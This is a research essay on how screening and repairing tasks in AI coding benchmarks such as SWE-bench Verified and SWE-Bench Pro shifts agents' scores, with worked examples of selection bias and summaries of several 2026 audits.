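The mix of time bands hardly affects the scores of the strongest current models. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 5 solves 98%, 97%, 90% and 100% of Verified's tasks in the four bands, from shortest to longest. If Verified had the original sample's mix of bands, the same rates would give a score less than one point lower. The rates may be similar partly because the model memorised some fixes, and the longest band has only three tasks.

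### Rises inside each time band

OpenAI accepts that Verified's shift toward shorter tasks may explain part of the rise, but it argues that Verified is not simply an easier set. If the filter had only changed the shares of short and long tasks, the solve rate within each time band would have stayed the same. Averaged over OpenAI's scaffolds, the rates within the bands rose instead, most clearly in the two bands under an hour, which contain most of the tasks. OpenAI considers this consistent with "removing impossible samples from all categories instead of removing difficult samples".

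SWE-bench Lite supports OpenAI's argument. OpenAI found that solve rates within each time band were about the same on Lite as on the full set. Lite has almost the same mix of time bands as Verified, yet agents do better on Verified than on Lite. Neubig and Wang report 41.7% on Lite and 53% on Verified for OpenHands, and Xia and colleagues report 32.0% and 38.8% for their own runs of Agentless with GPT-4o. Something other than the tasks' estimated length must explain these differences of about seven and 11 points.

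A higher solve rate within a band could come from removing impossible tasks. It could also come from removing harder tasks, because METR's timings showed that even the shortest band held tasks of very different lengths. If the reviewers tended to reject the harder tasks within a band, they would raise its solve rate even without removing any impossible ones.

A rise in a band's solve rate can come entirely from removing impossible tasks or entirely from removing hard ones, and the chart would look the same in both cases. Suppose a band has 100 tasks, of which an agent solves 30. Reviewers keep 50, of which the agent solves 20, so its solve rate in the band rises from 30% to 40%. The agent had solved 10 of the 50 removed tasks. If 25 of those 50 were impossible, the agent solved 40% of the other 25, the same rate as on the kept tasks, and the whole rise comes from removing impossible tasks.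 If none were impossible but they were harder, the agent solved 20% of them, and the whole rise comes from removing hard tasks.

There is some evidence that filtering removed hard tasks within the groups. Among tasks with fixes in several files, Ganhotra's counts show that the share with fixes in four or more fell from 27% in the full set to 14% in Verified, while the share with exactly two rose from 54% to 69%. The decomposition treats these tasks as one group, so some of the 2.5 points it attributes to better solve rates there probably come from the easier mix of tasks. This affects only a small part of the total, because most of the 20.7 points come from tasks with one-file fixes. For those tasks, the number of files can't distinguish a one-line correction from a rewritten module.

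OpenAI also has the least evidence on the longest tasks, where the filter removed the most. Verified has just 45 tasks estimated to take over an hour. If an agent solved 5 of them, solving two more would raise its rate from 11% to 16%.

Finer measures of difficulty would leave fewer possible explanations for the higher score. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) proposes scoring each task's difficulty with a model that predicts whether a reference agent would solve it, and reporting results for each quarter of the scale. These scores would capture more of the shift toward simpler tasks than two file groups do. But agents fail defective tasks as well as hard ones. If long tasks are defective more often, a score trained on agents' failures will count some defects as difficulty, and the decomposition will overstate the effect of the change in task mix.

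OpenAI's comparison therefore rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Verified has the same kind of tasks but a larger share of easy ones. It can't show whether the tasks removed from each difficulty band were impossible or just harder. Based on the scores alone, easier tasks could account for anything from about an eighth of the rise to nearly all of it.

### How often agents solved the removed tasks

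The two headline scores also imply a solve rate for the tasks that the screen removed. GPT-4o's score on the whole is an average of its scores on the surviving and the removed tasks, weighted by their shares. The reviewed tasks were a random sample of the full set, and 31.7% of them survived, so:

16% = 0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × (solve rate on removed tasks)

GPT-4o's solve rate on the removed tasks works out to 8.0%, or about 93 of roughly 1,160 tasks. That is about a quarter of its rate on the kept tasks, but it shows that the removed tasks weren't all impossible.

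This estimate is rough. It combines scores from separate tests, and OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, with default settings where the developers had not documented their own. Chance alone gives a margin of about three points either way if the two scores are treated as independent samples. The estimate also depends on the version of the scaffold. Xia and colleagues reported 38.8% on Verified, 5.6 points above OpenAI's figure for the same scaffold and model, and using their score in the formula lowers the estimate to about 5%.

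OpenAI also left about 39 survivors out of Verified, and nobody has published a score for all the survivors. The omitted tasks were probably all short, so GPT-4o might have solved a larger share of them. If it had solved half, the estimate would fall only to about 7.5%.

The meaning of GPT-4o's 8% pass rate on the removed tasks depends on how hard the passable ones were. If GPT-4o could solve those as often as the kept tasks, about 24% of the removed tasks were passable and the other 76% were impossible. If every removed task was passable, the removed tasks were much harder for GPT-4o than the kept ones. A pass also doesn't prove that a task was fair, since an agent can guess what a hidden test requires or remember the maintainers' fix.

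Comparing agents of different strength gives another clue. Ganhotra lists full-set scores for two commercial agents, Factory Code Droid and Honeycomb, and Xia and colleagues list Verified scores under the same names, so the same formula gives an estimate for each.

| System | Full set | Verified | Implied rate on removed tasks | Removed rate as a share of the Verified rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
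| Agentless with GPT-4o | 16.0% | 33.2% | 8.0% | 24% |
| Factory Code Droid | 19.3% | 37.0% | 11.0% | 30% |
| Honeycomb | 22.1% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 33% |
| OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 | 29.4% | 53.0% | 18.4% | 35% |

The last column rises with the strength of the agent. If the removed tasks were all either impossible or as easy as the kept ones, it would be the same for every agent and equal to the share of removed tasks that were passable. The rise could mean that some removed tasks were passable but harder than the kept ones, since a weak agent fails nearly all hard tasks and a stronger one solves some. Stronger models might also be better at guessing what a strict test requires, or might have memorized more of the published fixes.

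The pattern is only suggestive, because each row may combine different versions of a system and the differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be chance. OpenHands passed roughly 210 of the removed tasks if its estimate is about right, so at most about four in five of those tasks were impossible for every agent. OpenAI later found that Verified had also kept some flawed tests, so the screen didn't cleanly separate fair tasks from unfair ones.

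## Filtering by whether models solve the task

Running a model on a task is usually cheaper than paying three developers to read it. Some benchmark makers therefore keep a task only if a model has solved it, which is good evidence that it can be solved. Others examine a task only if models have failed it, because defects often cause failures. Both rules catch defects, but they also select tasks by the outcome the benchmark measures, so they can raise the score even when no task in the pool is defective.

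### A pool with no broken tasks

Suppose every task in a pool is clear and fairly tested. An agent solves tasks in the easy third on 80% of attempts, in the middle third on 30% and in the hard third on 10%, so its average solve rate is 40%. The makers run the agent four times on each task and keep the task if at least two runs succeed. A task with solve rate p is then kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³.

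| Group | Solve rate | Chance of survival | Share of the pool | Share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 97% | 33% | 71% |
| Middle | 30% | 35% | 33% | 25% |
| Hard | 10% | 5% | 33% | 4% |

The filter keeps 46% of the pool. In new runs on the kept tasks, the same agent solves about 65%, so selection alone adds 25 points. The success rate on these tasks in the trial runs is even higher, at 74%, because a task of medium difficulty is kept only when its trial runs happen to go well. Makers who publish the trial-run success rate as the score include this luck on top of the selection bias.

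The filter also favours agents whose strengths match those of the trial agent. Suppose a different agent solves 60% of the easy tasks and 30% of each of the other two groups. It also averages 40% on the pool, but it scores 51% on the kept tasks, 13 points behind an agent with the same pool average.

A looser rule introduces less bias. If the makers ran the agent eight times and kept every task it solved at least once, 57% of the hard tasks would survive and the average solve rate would rise only to 45%. But one success in eight is weaker evidence that a task is fair, since the agent may have guessed a detail that the specification omits.

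### Dropping tasks that models usually fail

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) used a rule much like the one in the example. Their dataset records people's opinions of error reports written by "judges", language models that check an agent's work step by step. Some of that work came from DA-Code, a benchmark of data analysis with code that includes underspecified tasks. One task requires purchase statistics by device and gender but doesn't specify rounding. An agent gave an average price of 400.75, the answer key had 400.7475035663338, and the grader marked the answer wrong.

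To remove such tasks, the team ran two models, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on every task in two sections of DA-Code. It discarded any task on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, which left 50 tasks. A threshold like this can remove a task because the analysis is difficult, as well as because a rounding rule is unstated. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that it "biases tasks to an easier subset" but accept this for two reasons. False failures from DA-Code's own grader could mislead the people assessing the judges. The dataset is also meant to measure judges, not agents, and easier tasks produce more correct work on which a judge might wrongly report an error.

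These are good reasons for a dataset that nobody will use to rank agents, but the choice of tasks may still affect what the dataset shows about judges. On DA-Code, people fully endorsed 43% of the error reports from the judge Qwen3 and 60% of those from GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort. Those shares depend partly on how many real errors the agents make, so harder tasks could give different figures.

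### Keeping tasks that no model had solved

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, took a different approach to unsolved tasks. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, gives an agent chains of 20 requests, each starting from the code as it stood after the previous one. Each request corresponds to a change that developers made to a Python project. A model wrote the request's specification from the tests that came with the change, and those tests serve as the hidden tests.

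In August 2026, models attempted 14,921 candidate requests "blind", from the specification alone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried each request eight times, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol then made eight attempts at each one Opus had never solved.

| Result of the blind attempts | Candidates | Requests in the final benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 solved it at least once | 8,695 (58.3%) | 3,183 (72.3%) |
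| Only GPT-5.6-sol solved it | 816 (5.5%) | 263 (6.0%) |
| Neither solved it | 5,145 (34.5%) | 886 (20.1%) |
| Runs incomplete | 265 (1.8%) | 72 (1.6%) |

Cuadron and Gupta treated a model's failure on a request as a reason to check the request, not as proof that it was invalid. Two models searched the unsolved requests for behaviour that the hidden tests demand but the specification omits. If they found a gap in a request that could still become part of a chain, a model rewrote the text. If they found no gap, the request stayed as long as the developers' own change passed every hidden test in a reference run. The benchmark contains 575 such requests, labelled "hard but fair". Three models from different companies later read every specification still under consideration, solved or not, and all three had to accept the same text.

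Unsolved requests were still less likely to reach the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta report that 37% of the solved candidates were included, compared with 17% of those that both models failed. Both percentages appear to include benchmark requests from a second pool of projects outside the 14,921 candidates. Without that pool, the figures are about 25% and 13%, still a ratio of nearly two to one.

The other checks probably produced this gap, since no step removed a request just because models had failed it. A request needed an agreed specification, a software environment that ran reliably and 19 usable neighbours to form a chain. Models are less likely to solve requests with unclear text or a fragile set-up, and those requests are also more likely to fail one of these checks.

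The final runs suggest that few of the unsolved requests were exceptionally hard. Agents completed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the solved ones. Opus 4.8 completed 66% of all requests in the chains, so it must have completed most of those it had failed eight times in August. Between August and the final runs, the review rewrote 22.7% of the specifications and the team repaired many of the environments. Either change may have removed an obstacle.

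Dropping every unsolved request would therefore have changed the average solve rate on requests by less than a point, but it would have discarded a fifth of the benchmark and left only 76 of the 280 chains intact. The main weakness in the evidence is that every fairness judgment came from a model that could see the hidden tests. Cuadron and Gupta have prepared a human review of 80 requests but have no results yet.

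### Automated filters on real requests

Models can also screen tasks by reading them. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turns its developers' requests to a coding assistant into a benchmark called Harvest. An agent receives the developer's exact words, and tests taken from Meta's codebase check the result. The codebase changes so quickly that tasks expire, and the team has to rebuild the benchmark regularly. People could not review every task each time, so the filters are automatic.

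| Stage | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Matching requests to code | Requests that never led to a merged change, and changes that took more than one conversation |
| Checking the prompt | Prompts that cite the solution, automated messages, and requests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classes as untestable, such as edits to documentation |
| Undoing the change in today's code | Changes that conflict with later edits |
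| Judging the tests | Tests that a model finds unconnected to the change |
| Running the tests | Tests that pass without the change, or fail for a known technical reason |

Tens of thousands of candidate changes shrank to 132 tasks. None of these stages runs a model on the task to see whether it succeeds, but the source of the requests has a similar effect. Harvest uses only conversations in which the developer wrote a single prompt and later merged a change, which excludes requests where the assistant failed or needed further guidance. This resembles keeping tasks that a model once solved, with the developer as the judge, but only loosely. Developers may have edited the assistant's code before merging it, and the five models that Meta tested solved only 42.9% to 58.2% of the tasks.

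The check on prompts also discards valid tasks. Two researchers relabelled 100 prompts, 50 that the classifier had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Three of the accepted prompts were untestable, and ten of the rejected ones were testable. Five of those ten were casual requests for a code change, such as "Can you add some logs", that the classifier had mistaken for requests to investigate a problem.

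Jha and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error because it shrinks the benchmark only "slightly" and keeps the scores reliable. The size of the loss depends on how many prompts the classifier rejects. With the same error rates and three rejections for every acceptance, it would discard about two in five of the testable requests. If it tends to misread casually worded requests, it would also discard a larger share of those than of other testable requests.

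Filtering removes some kinds of tasks more often than others. Compared with an earlier version of the pipeline that ran the tests before judging their relevance, the current one kept every task that fixed types, builds or code style, about 84% of feature requests, and 60% of tasks that removed unused code. Deleting unused code or reorganising a module rarely makes a failing test pass. Jha and colleagues describe the resulting set as "likely skewed toward cleaner, better-specified tasks".

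### Checking only the failures

An audit that looks only at failed tasks can find overly strict tests but not weak ones, because weak tests let wrong work pass. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, but strict tests rejected correct work in 15 of the 30 failures, and weak tests accepted wrong work in 10 of the 70 passes. The audit could find the 15 wrongly rejected solutions but not the 10 wrongly accepted ones.

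| Clean-up | Tasks left | Successes | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Remove the 15 tasks with strict tests | 85 | 70 | 82% |
| Also remove the 10 tasks with weak tests | 75 | 60 | 80% |

Auditing only the failures raises the score by 12 points, and auditing the successes as well lowers it by two. Even the two-sided audit overstates how often the agent does good work on this pool. The agent's work was correct on 75 of the 100 tasks, but its success rate on the 75 tasks that were kept is 80%. On the 25 that were removed, it did well on 15, or 60%.

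The difference between the two audits grows with the number of weak tests. If 20 of the 70 successes were false, the two-sided figure would be 50 out of 65, or 77%, while the one-sided figure would stay at 82%. The problem also gets worse as agents improve. When an agent solves 95 of 100 tasks, a one-sided audit examines only the five it failed, so it misses every weak test the agent exploited. The audit also helps the audited agent more than its rivals, since it removes only tasks that agent failed, some of which another agent may have passed.

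Harvest shows that the tasks models solve can include defective ones. In an early version of the pipeline, some tests failed on the old code because of a temporary infrastructure fault, so they seemed to test the developer's change. In later evaluations those tests passed even when the agent had changed nothing, which inflated the solve rates. An auditor who read only failed attempts would have missed these tasks. Running every task's tests on unchanged code finds them without anyone reading an attempt.

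One-sided audits are common because they save labour. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified examined tasks that models often failed. Pisupati and colleagues similarly asked people to review only the runs in which a judge had reported at least one error. Reviewing a run took 20 to 30 minutes even with the reported errors marked, and in an unmarked run people would have had to search for errors from scratch. Their dataset therefore shows how often the errors a judge reports are real, but not how many errors the judge misses.

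The first search for gaps in BOBA-Bench was also one-sided, since it covered only requests that both models had failed. The later review covered every specification, but it assessed whether the text gave an engineer enough information to pass the tests. This reveals strict tests but not weak ones. Weak tests may matter less in this benchmark, because the model that wrote the specifications was told to describe only behaviour that the tests check.

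After running the evaluation, Cuadron and Gupta dropped another 14 chains, leaving 280. In each, a model had failed a hidden test when it built on its own earlier code but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. They concluded that the test relied on details of the developers' earlier code that the specification didn't require. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if agents' code were a worse foundation than human code, which is what the benchmark measures. Cuadron and Gupta report a difference of less than four points for every model, and dropping chains because of such failures tends to shrink that difference.

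### Keeping the tasks in the middle

Benchmark makers sometimes select tasks by solve rate solely to save money. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, notes that one effort to run agents on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000, and proposes testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved in 30% to 70% of attempts. The idea comes from exam theory, where if an agent has probability p of solving a task, the result gives information about its ability in proportion to p(1 − p). This quantity is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.09 at 10% or 90%, so tasks that almost all or almost no agents solve do little to distinguish between them.

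Across seven benchmarks, the rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and kept the agents in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation with the full benchmark of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Choosing the hardest tasks instead gave a correlation of only 0.64, because agents can't be ranked on tasks they all fail. The rule doesn't suit every benchmark. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, a set of research coding problems, were in the middle range.

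The subset did much worse at reproducing the scores themselves. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions from a subset explained 90% of the variation in full scores for scaffolds the method had seen, and 65% for scaffolds it had not. Ndzomga therefore advises reporting rankings, not raw scores, from the subset, and considers the method unsuitable for claims about absolute capability.

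Unlike a rule that keeps solved tasks, this one removes both the easiest and the hardest tasks, so it can raise or lower a score. In the invented pool above, it would keep only the middle third, and the agent's score would fall from 40% to 30%. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, measured the effect on ten real benchmarks. They used a stricter version of the rule, keeping the 20% of tasks where other agents' success rates were closest to 50%, and compared an agent's score on those tasks with its score on the whole benchmark.

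| Benchmark | Typical agent's failure rate | Error with random tasks (points) | Error with mid-range tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 27% | 3.3 | 12.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 73% | 3.0 | 20.4 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 77% | 9.3 | 31.1 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 60% | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 52% | 5.9 | 5.0 |

Mid-range selection did worse than random sampling on eight of the ten benchmarks. The exceptions were TAU-bench Airline and GAIA, where typical agents fail about half of the tasks or a little more.

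Whether the rule makes agents look weaker or stronger depends on whether the benchmark has more easy or hard tasks. Agents solve most of SWE-bench Verified, so the rule removed mainly easy tasks, and the typical agent failed about 40 of the 100 selected tasks instead of the 27 it would fail in a random sample. Agents fail most of SWE-Bench Pro, so there the rule removed mainly hard tasks, and the typical agent failed 64 of about 122 selected tasks instead of 89.

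The gap between two systems can also change a lot while their ranking stays the same. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested automatic checks that block an airline's customer-service agent from making changes that company policy forbids. On all 50 tasks of the benchmark, the checks raised GPT-4o mini's solve rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points. In the same run, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks that the researchers had chosen for their many such violations.

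The checks helped in both cases, so the two systems ranked the same way, but the chosen tasks made the gain look more than twice as large. On the other 42 tasks, the gain works out to about nine points. Reddy and colleagues treat 12.4 points as the result to report and the figure from the eight tasks as an upper bound. They add that tasks selected because a cheap model failed them may not be hard for a stronger one.

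## Whether the removed tasks were hard or broken

Solve rates alone cannot show whether a filter removed broken tasks or hard ones. Telling the two apart requires correcting the fault, changing nothing else, and checking whether agents then succeed.

Suppose agents solve 10% of a group of suspect tasks and 70% of sound tasks of similar size. If correcting the faults raises the solve rate on the suspect tasks to 70%, the faults explained all the extra difficulty. If the rate rises only to 40%, the faults explained half, and a filter that dropped the tasks would also have removed real difficulty. If the rate stays at 10%, either the tasks were hard or the repair missed another fault.

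A repair can also make a task too easy. Adding the missing detail to the specification may give away part of the solution, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that more explicit requirements change the agent's task. Loosening the test may let incorrect solutions pass. Either repair would also raise the solve rate on a sound task, so a higher solve rate after repair is hard to interpret unless the repairer makes the same kind of change to some sound tasks.

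### Engineers' audits of failed tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI looked for faults in the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of functions that the specification omits | 18.8% | 26 |
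| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material fault | 40.6% | 56 |

The 82 faulty tasks are 59.4% of those reviewed and 16.4% of Verified. If nobody could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the strongest agents' remaining failures could have come from faults. But the engineers found nothing materially wrong with the other 56 tasks they reviewed, and a filter that dropped every task o3 struggled with would have removed those too.

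The audit has no comparison group, because the engineers did not review the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Some of those tasks probably have strict tests too, so the 59.4% figure doesn't show how much a fault raises the chance of failure. OpenAI also didn't repair the tasks and rerun them, so the result depends on the engineers' judgment that correct solutions would fail.

In July 2026 OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks that it had recommended to replace Verified. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

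In one review, AI agents investigated each task with access to the repository and could run its tests. A task counted as fair if nearby code or the project's conventions settled a detail that the prompt left open, and as underspecified if nothing in the repository settled it. After several passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

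In the other review, five engineers judged each task from the prompt, the tests and the maintainers' fix before they looked at the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI takes the agents' lower figure as a sign that the agents were conservative. The agents may also have resolved some ambiguities by searching the code, which the engineers' instructions emphasised less.

Not every broken task was too hard. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the figure from the agents' review was 4.1%. Those tasks inflate scores, while other broken tasks mislead an agent that follows instructions exactly. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue, whose text asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

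### Loosening the tests

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, went further by correcting overly strict tests and regrading work that had failed. To find those tests, they gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's specification and hidden tests, but not the repository or the maintainers' fix. They instructed the models to consider the correct fixes that different competent developers might write from the specification, and to judge whether all of them would pass.

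Both models scored each task from 1 to 4. A score of 3 meant that the tests accepted only one of several valid choices, such as an exact error message. A score of 4 meant that the tests checked how the fix was written, for example by calling a private function. A task was flagged only if both models gave it a 3 or 4. One flagged Django task is to stop a date-entry form from crashing when a user submits an enormous year. The test requires the exact result "0-0-0", which does not appear in the issue. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would fail.

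To measure the error rate, Aggarwal and Hu collected tasks with a known answer. They wrote the prompt using 138 of them and then ran it once on the other 206.

| Held-out tasks | Flagged by both models |
|---|---|
| Removed from SWE-bench in 2024 after all three reviewers objected to the tests | 65 of 67 (97%) |
| SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another team later repaired for strict tests | 35 of 45 (78%) |
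| Verified tasks that all three reviewers accepted and at least 90% of top systems solve | 4 of 94 (4%) |

GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 18% of the sound tasks. Requiring both models to agree removed most of these false alarms and reduced the share of faulty tasks caught by only five points, from 94% to 89%.

The 97% suggests that reviewers were usually right in 2024 when they all objected to a task's tests. But this group includes only tasks with clear issue text, and its 112 tasks are fewer than a tenth of the roughly 1,200 reviewed tasks that OpenAI left out of Verified. The result doesn't cover tasks removed over a single reviewer's objection.

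The 4% false-alarm rate was measured on tasks that nearly every strong agent solves. The rate for hard tasks is unknown, and it could be higher because hard tasks give the models more details to question. The four false alarms were also debatable, because the tests in each task did require a choice that the specification left open, such as the order of a list. Agents passed because they tended to make the same choice as the maintainers.

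### Flags and difficulty

The method flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%). The 30 best public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The method flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved.

Overly strict tests would produce this, but so would models reacting to difficulty. An appendix by Aggarwal and Hu splits the results by the reviewers' 2024 time estimates.

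| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Flagged | Solve rate, flagged | Solve rate, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

The longest tasks were flagged more than four times as often as the shortest. Dropping every flagged task would leave 19 of the 45 long tasks and reduce their share of the benchmark from 9% to 5%, so a second round of filtering would shift the benchmark further toward short tasks, as the first round did.

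However, the time estimates explain little of the 57-point gap in solve rates. If the unflagged tasks had the same mix of short and long tasks as the flagged ones, their average solve rate would be about 83% instead of 88%, a difference of five points. The time bands are wide, and the flagged tasks within a band may still be harder, so this comparison can't show whether they were hard or broken unless they are repaired.

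### What loosened tests let through

For the repair, Aggarwal and Hu gathered 2,186 patches from the 30 submissions. Each had failed a flagged task's new tests without breaking anything that worked before. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to accept other reasonable fixes, without seeing any of these patches. An edited test was valid only if the unfixed code still failed it, and the maintainers' fix and patches that had passed the original tests still passed. The model produced valid edits for 93 of the 108 tasks concerned. It declined to edit the other 15, on the grounds that their tests matched the specification.

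With the loosened tests, 1,331 of the 2,186 patches passed, or 61%. In one pylint task, the program must stop storing data in a folder in the user's home directory and follow a published standard. The issue names the folder the standard prescribes, but the hidden test requires the cache folder instead. All 30 submissions failed the original test and passed the loosened one.

A looser test passes more patches even if the original was fair, so the 61% alone does not give the share of failed patches that were correct. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. The difference of 32 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 50) is better evidence that the original tests were too strict.

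Most of the 29% came from incorrect patches. Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 newly passing patches, and in four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The loosened tests for flagged tasks can also accept incorrect patches. For example, the new pylint test would accept any full path that contains the program's name, even one to a temporary folder, which the issue does not support.

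A second comparison mainly shows that the model is consistent. Aggarwal and Hu let it decide for itself whether to loosen a test, and it changed 82 of the 108 flagged tasks and none of the 79 unflagged ones, so 49% of the patches passed in the flagged group and 0% in the unflagged group. This model was also one of the two that had flagged the tasks, so it had already scored the tests in the unflagged group as fair.

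The results for tasks that no top submission solved are more informative. For flagged tasks of this kind, 545 of 745 regraded patches (73%) passed the loosened tests. For unflagged ones, none of 30 passed, even though the model had to loosen something in their tests. Thirty patches is a small sample, but we would expect this pattern if the flagged tasks were mostly broken and the unflagged ones were hard.

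### Dropping a task or repairing it

These numbers give a rough estimate of the selection bias from dropping flagged tasks. The 30 submissions made 3,510 attempts at the 117 flagged tasks and passed about 1,076, or 31%. Counting all 1,331 newly passing patches as correct would raise this solve rate to 69%. A stricter calculation, which subtracts the 29% of failed patches that might pass any loosened test, gives 51%. Both rates are well below the 83% for unflagged tasks with the same mix of time estimates.

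| Treatment of the 117 flagged tasks | Average score of the 30 submissions on Verified |
|---|---|
| Left as they are | 74% |
| Repaired, with the harsher calculation | 79% |
| Repaired, counting every newly passing patch | 83% |
| Dropped | 88% |

Dropping the flagged tasks raises the average score by 13 points. Repairing them raises it by five to nine, so between a third and two thirds of the 13-point rise would be selection bias. The share could be lower, because 24 of the flagged tasks had no usable repair and some of them may be faulty. It could also be higher if loosening let through more wrong patches on flagged tasks than on the control tasks. The estimate applies to tasks that survived the 2024 screen, and the share might differ for the much larger group that the screen removed.

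Repairing only the tests that are too strict would also give a one-sided correction. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened Verified's tests and regraded 11,041 previously passing patches from its top 30 agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The stronger tests removed more passes than Aggarwal and Hu's repairs could add, so Verified's faulty tests may have inflated scores overall, even though they made some tasks impossible.

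Strict tests still matter for studies that assume they are rare. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the automatic grader with maintainers' judgments and counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject. METR considered this fairly reasonable because human reviewers had screened Verified for overly strict tests. If many of the patches in Aggarwal and Hu's study were correct, METR underestimated how many of the agents' patches maintainers would accept.

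Counting the newly passing patches would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places. But the ranks already meant little. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared each neighbouring pair among Verified's top 30 on the same tasks and found no statistically significant differences. The typical gap between neighbours was one task.

### When the specification omits a name

Aggarwal and Hu studied mostly short repairs. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined much larger tasks from SWE-Milestone, where an agent builds successive releases of a software project. According to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), the benchmark has 98 graded milestones from seven projects, and each changes 27 files on average. The specifications average 1,348 words but can still omit the name of a function or module that the hidden tests use.

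Ding wrote a program that finds every name, path and fixed value a test depends on and flags those the agent could not have known. On tasks held back for validation, 89.2% of its flags were correct, and it caught 92.9% of the dependencies it should have flagged. In 25 of the 98 milestones, it found at least one test that needs a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer.

In many languages, tests compile together in units, so if one test refers to a function that doesn't exist, none of the tests in its unit can run. In 35 published runs, units that depended on an unstated name failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

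That comparison could still reflect difficulty, since larger changes introduce more names. Ding therefore took the projects' own correct solutions and withheld one hidden name at a time. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled. The missing name alone caused these failures, because the rest of each solution was correct.

Agents would not necessarily succeed if they had the missing names. If similar units are a fair guide, units with a missing name would still fail about 48% of the time after a repair, so roughly three in five of their failures would have happened anyway. Removing the affected tests didn't change the leaderboard's ranking, but it shifted scores within individual projects. The unrepaired tests also favoured agents that reproduced the original developers' names.

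A compile failure can also come from the agent's mistakes rather than a gap in the specification. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents extend a program in stages, 236 of 1,304 failed stages failed because the hidden tests would not compile. The agents caused 228 of these, often by using the wrong types or leaving out a required function. *FeatureArc* also checked 60 failed stages against what the agent had been given. The requirement the agent missed was stated in a specification for 34 stages, followed from the specifications for 12, and followed from the starting code for 14, so on this evidence all 60 failures were fair.

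*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tested hints that gave agents only the names of selected functions and variables. Longer lists of names sometimes raised solve rates, but the effect varied between models and benchmarks. This suggests that missing names were not the only obstacle.

Ding's results for four other benchmarks do support screening. The program found gaps in a third or more of the tasks where the specifications were release notes or summaries written by a model, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

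### How far auditors agree

Five audits of the same 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks show how much the result depends on the auditor. Two are OpenAI's reviews, and a third uses Aggarwal and Hu's method, which looks only for strict tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a model score the official tests from 0 to 100 and kept tasks whose tests scored at least 80. The benchmark's own revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), combined audits by AI agents with 404 hours of work by 23 engineers.

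| Audit | Tasks judged faulty | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, strict tests only | 258 | 35% |
| *SWEPatchTest*, low test quality | 270 | 37% |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or retired | 480 | 66% |

The middle three figures are close, but they count different things and may cover different tasks. The highest count comes from people repairing the benchmark, who had reason to correct small flaws that would not make a task unfair. Aggarwal and Hu's models could not see the repository, so they may have flagged some ambiguities that OpenAI's agents would have resolved by reading the code.

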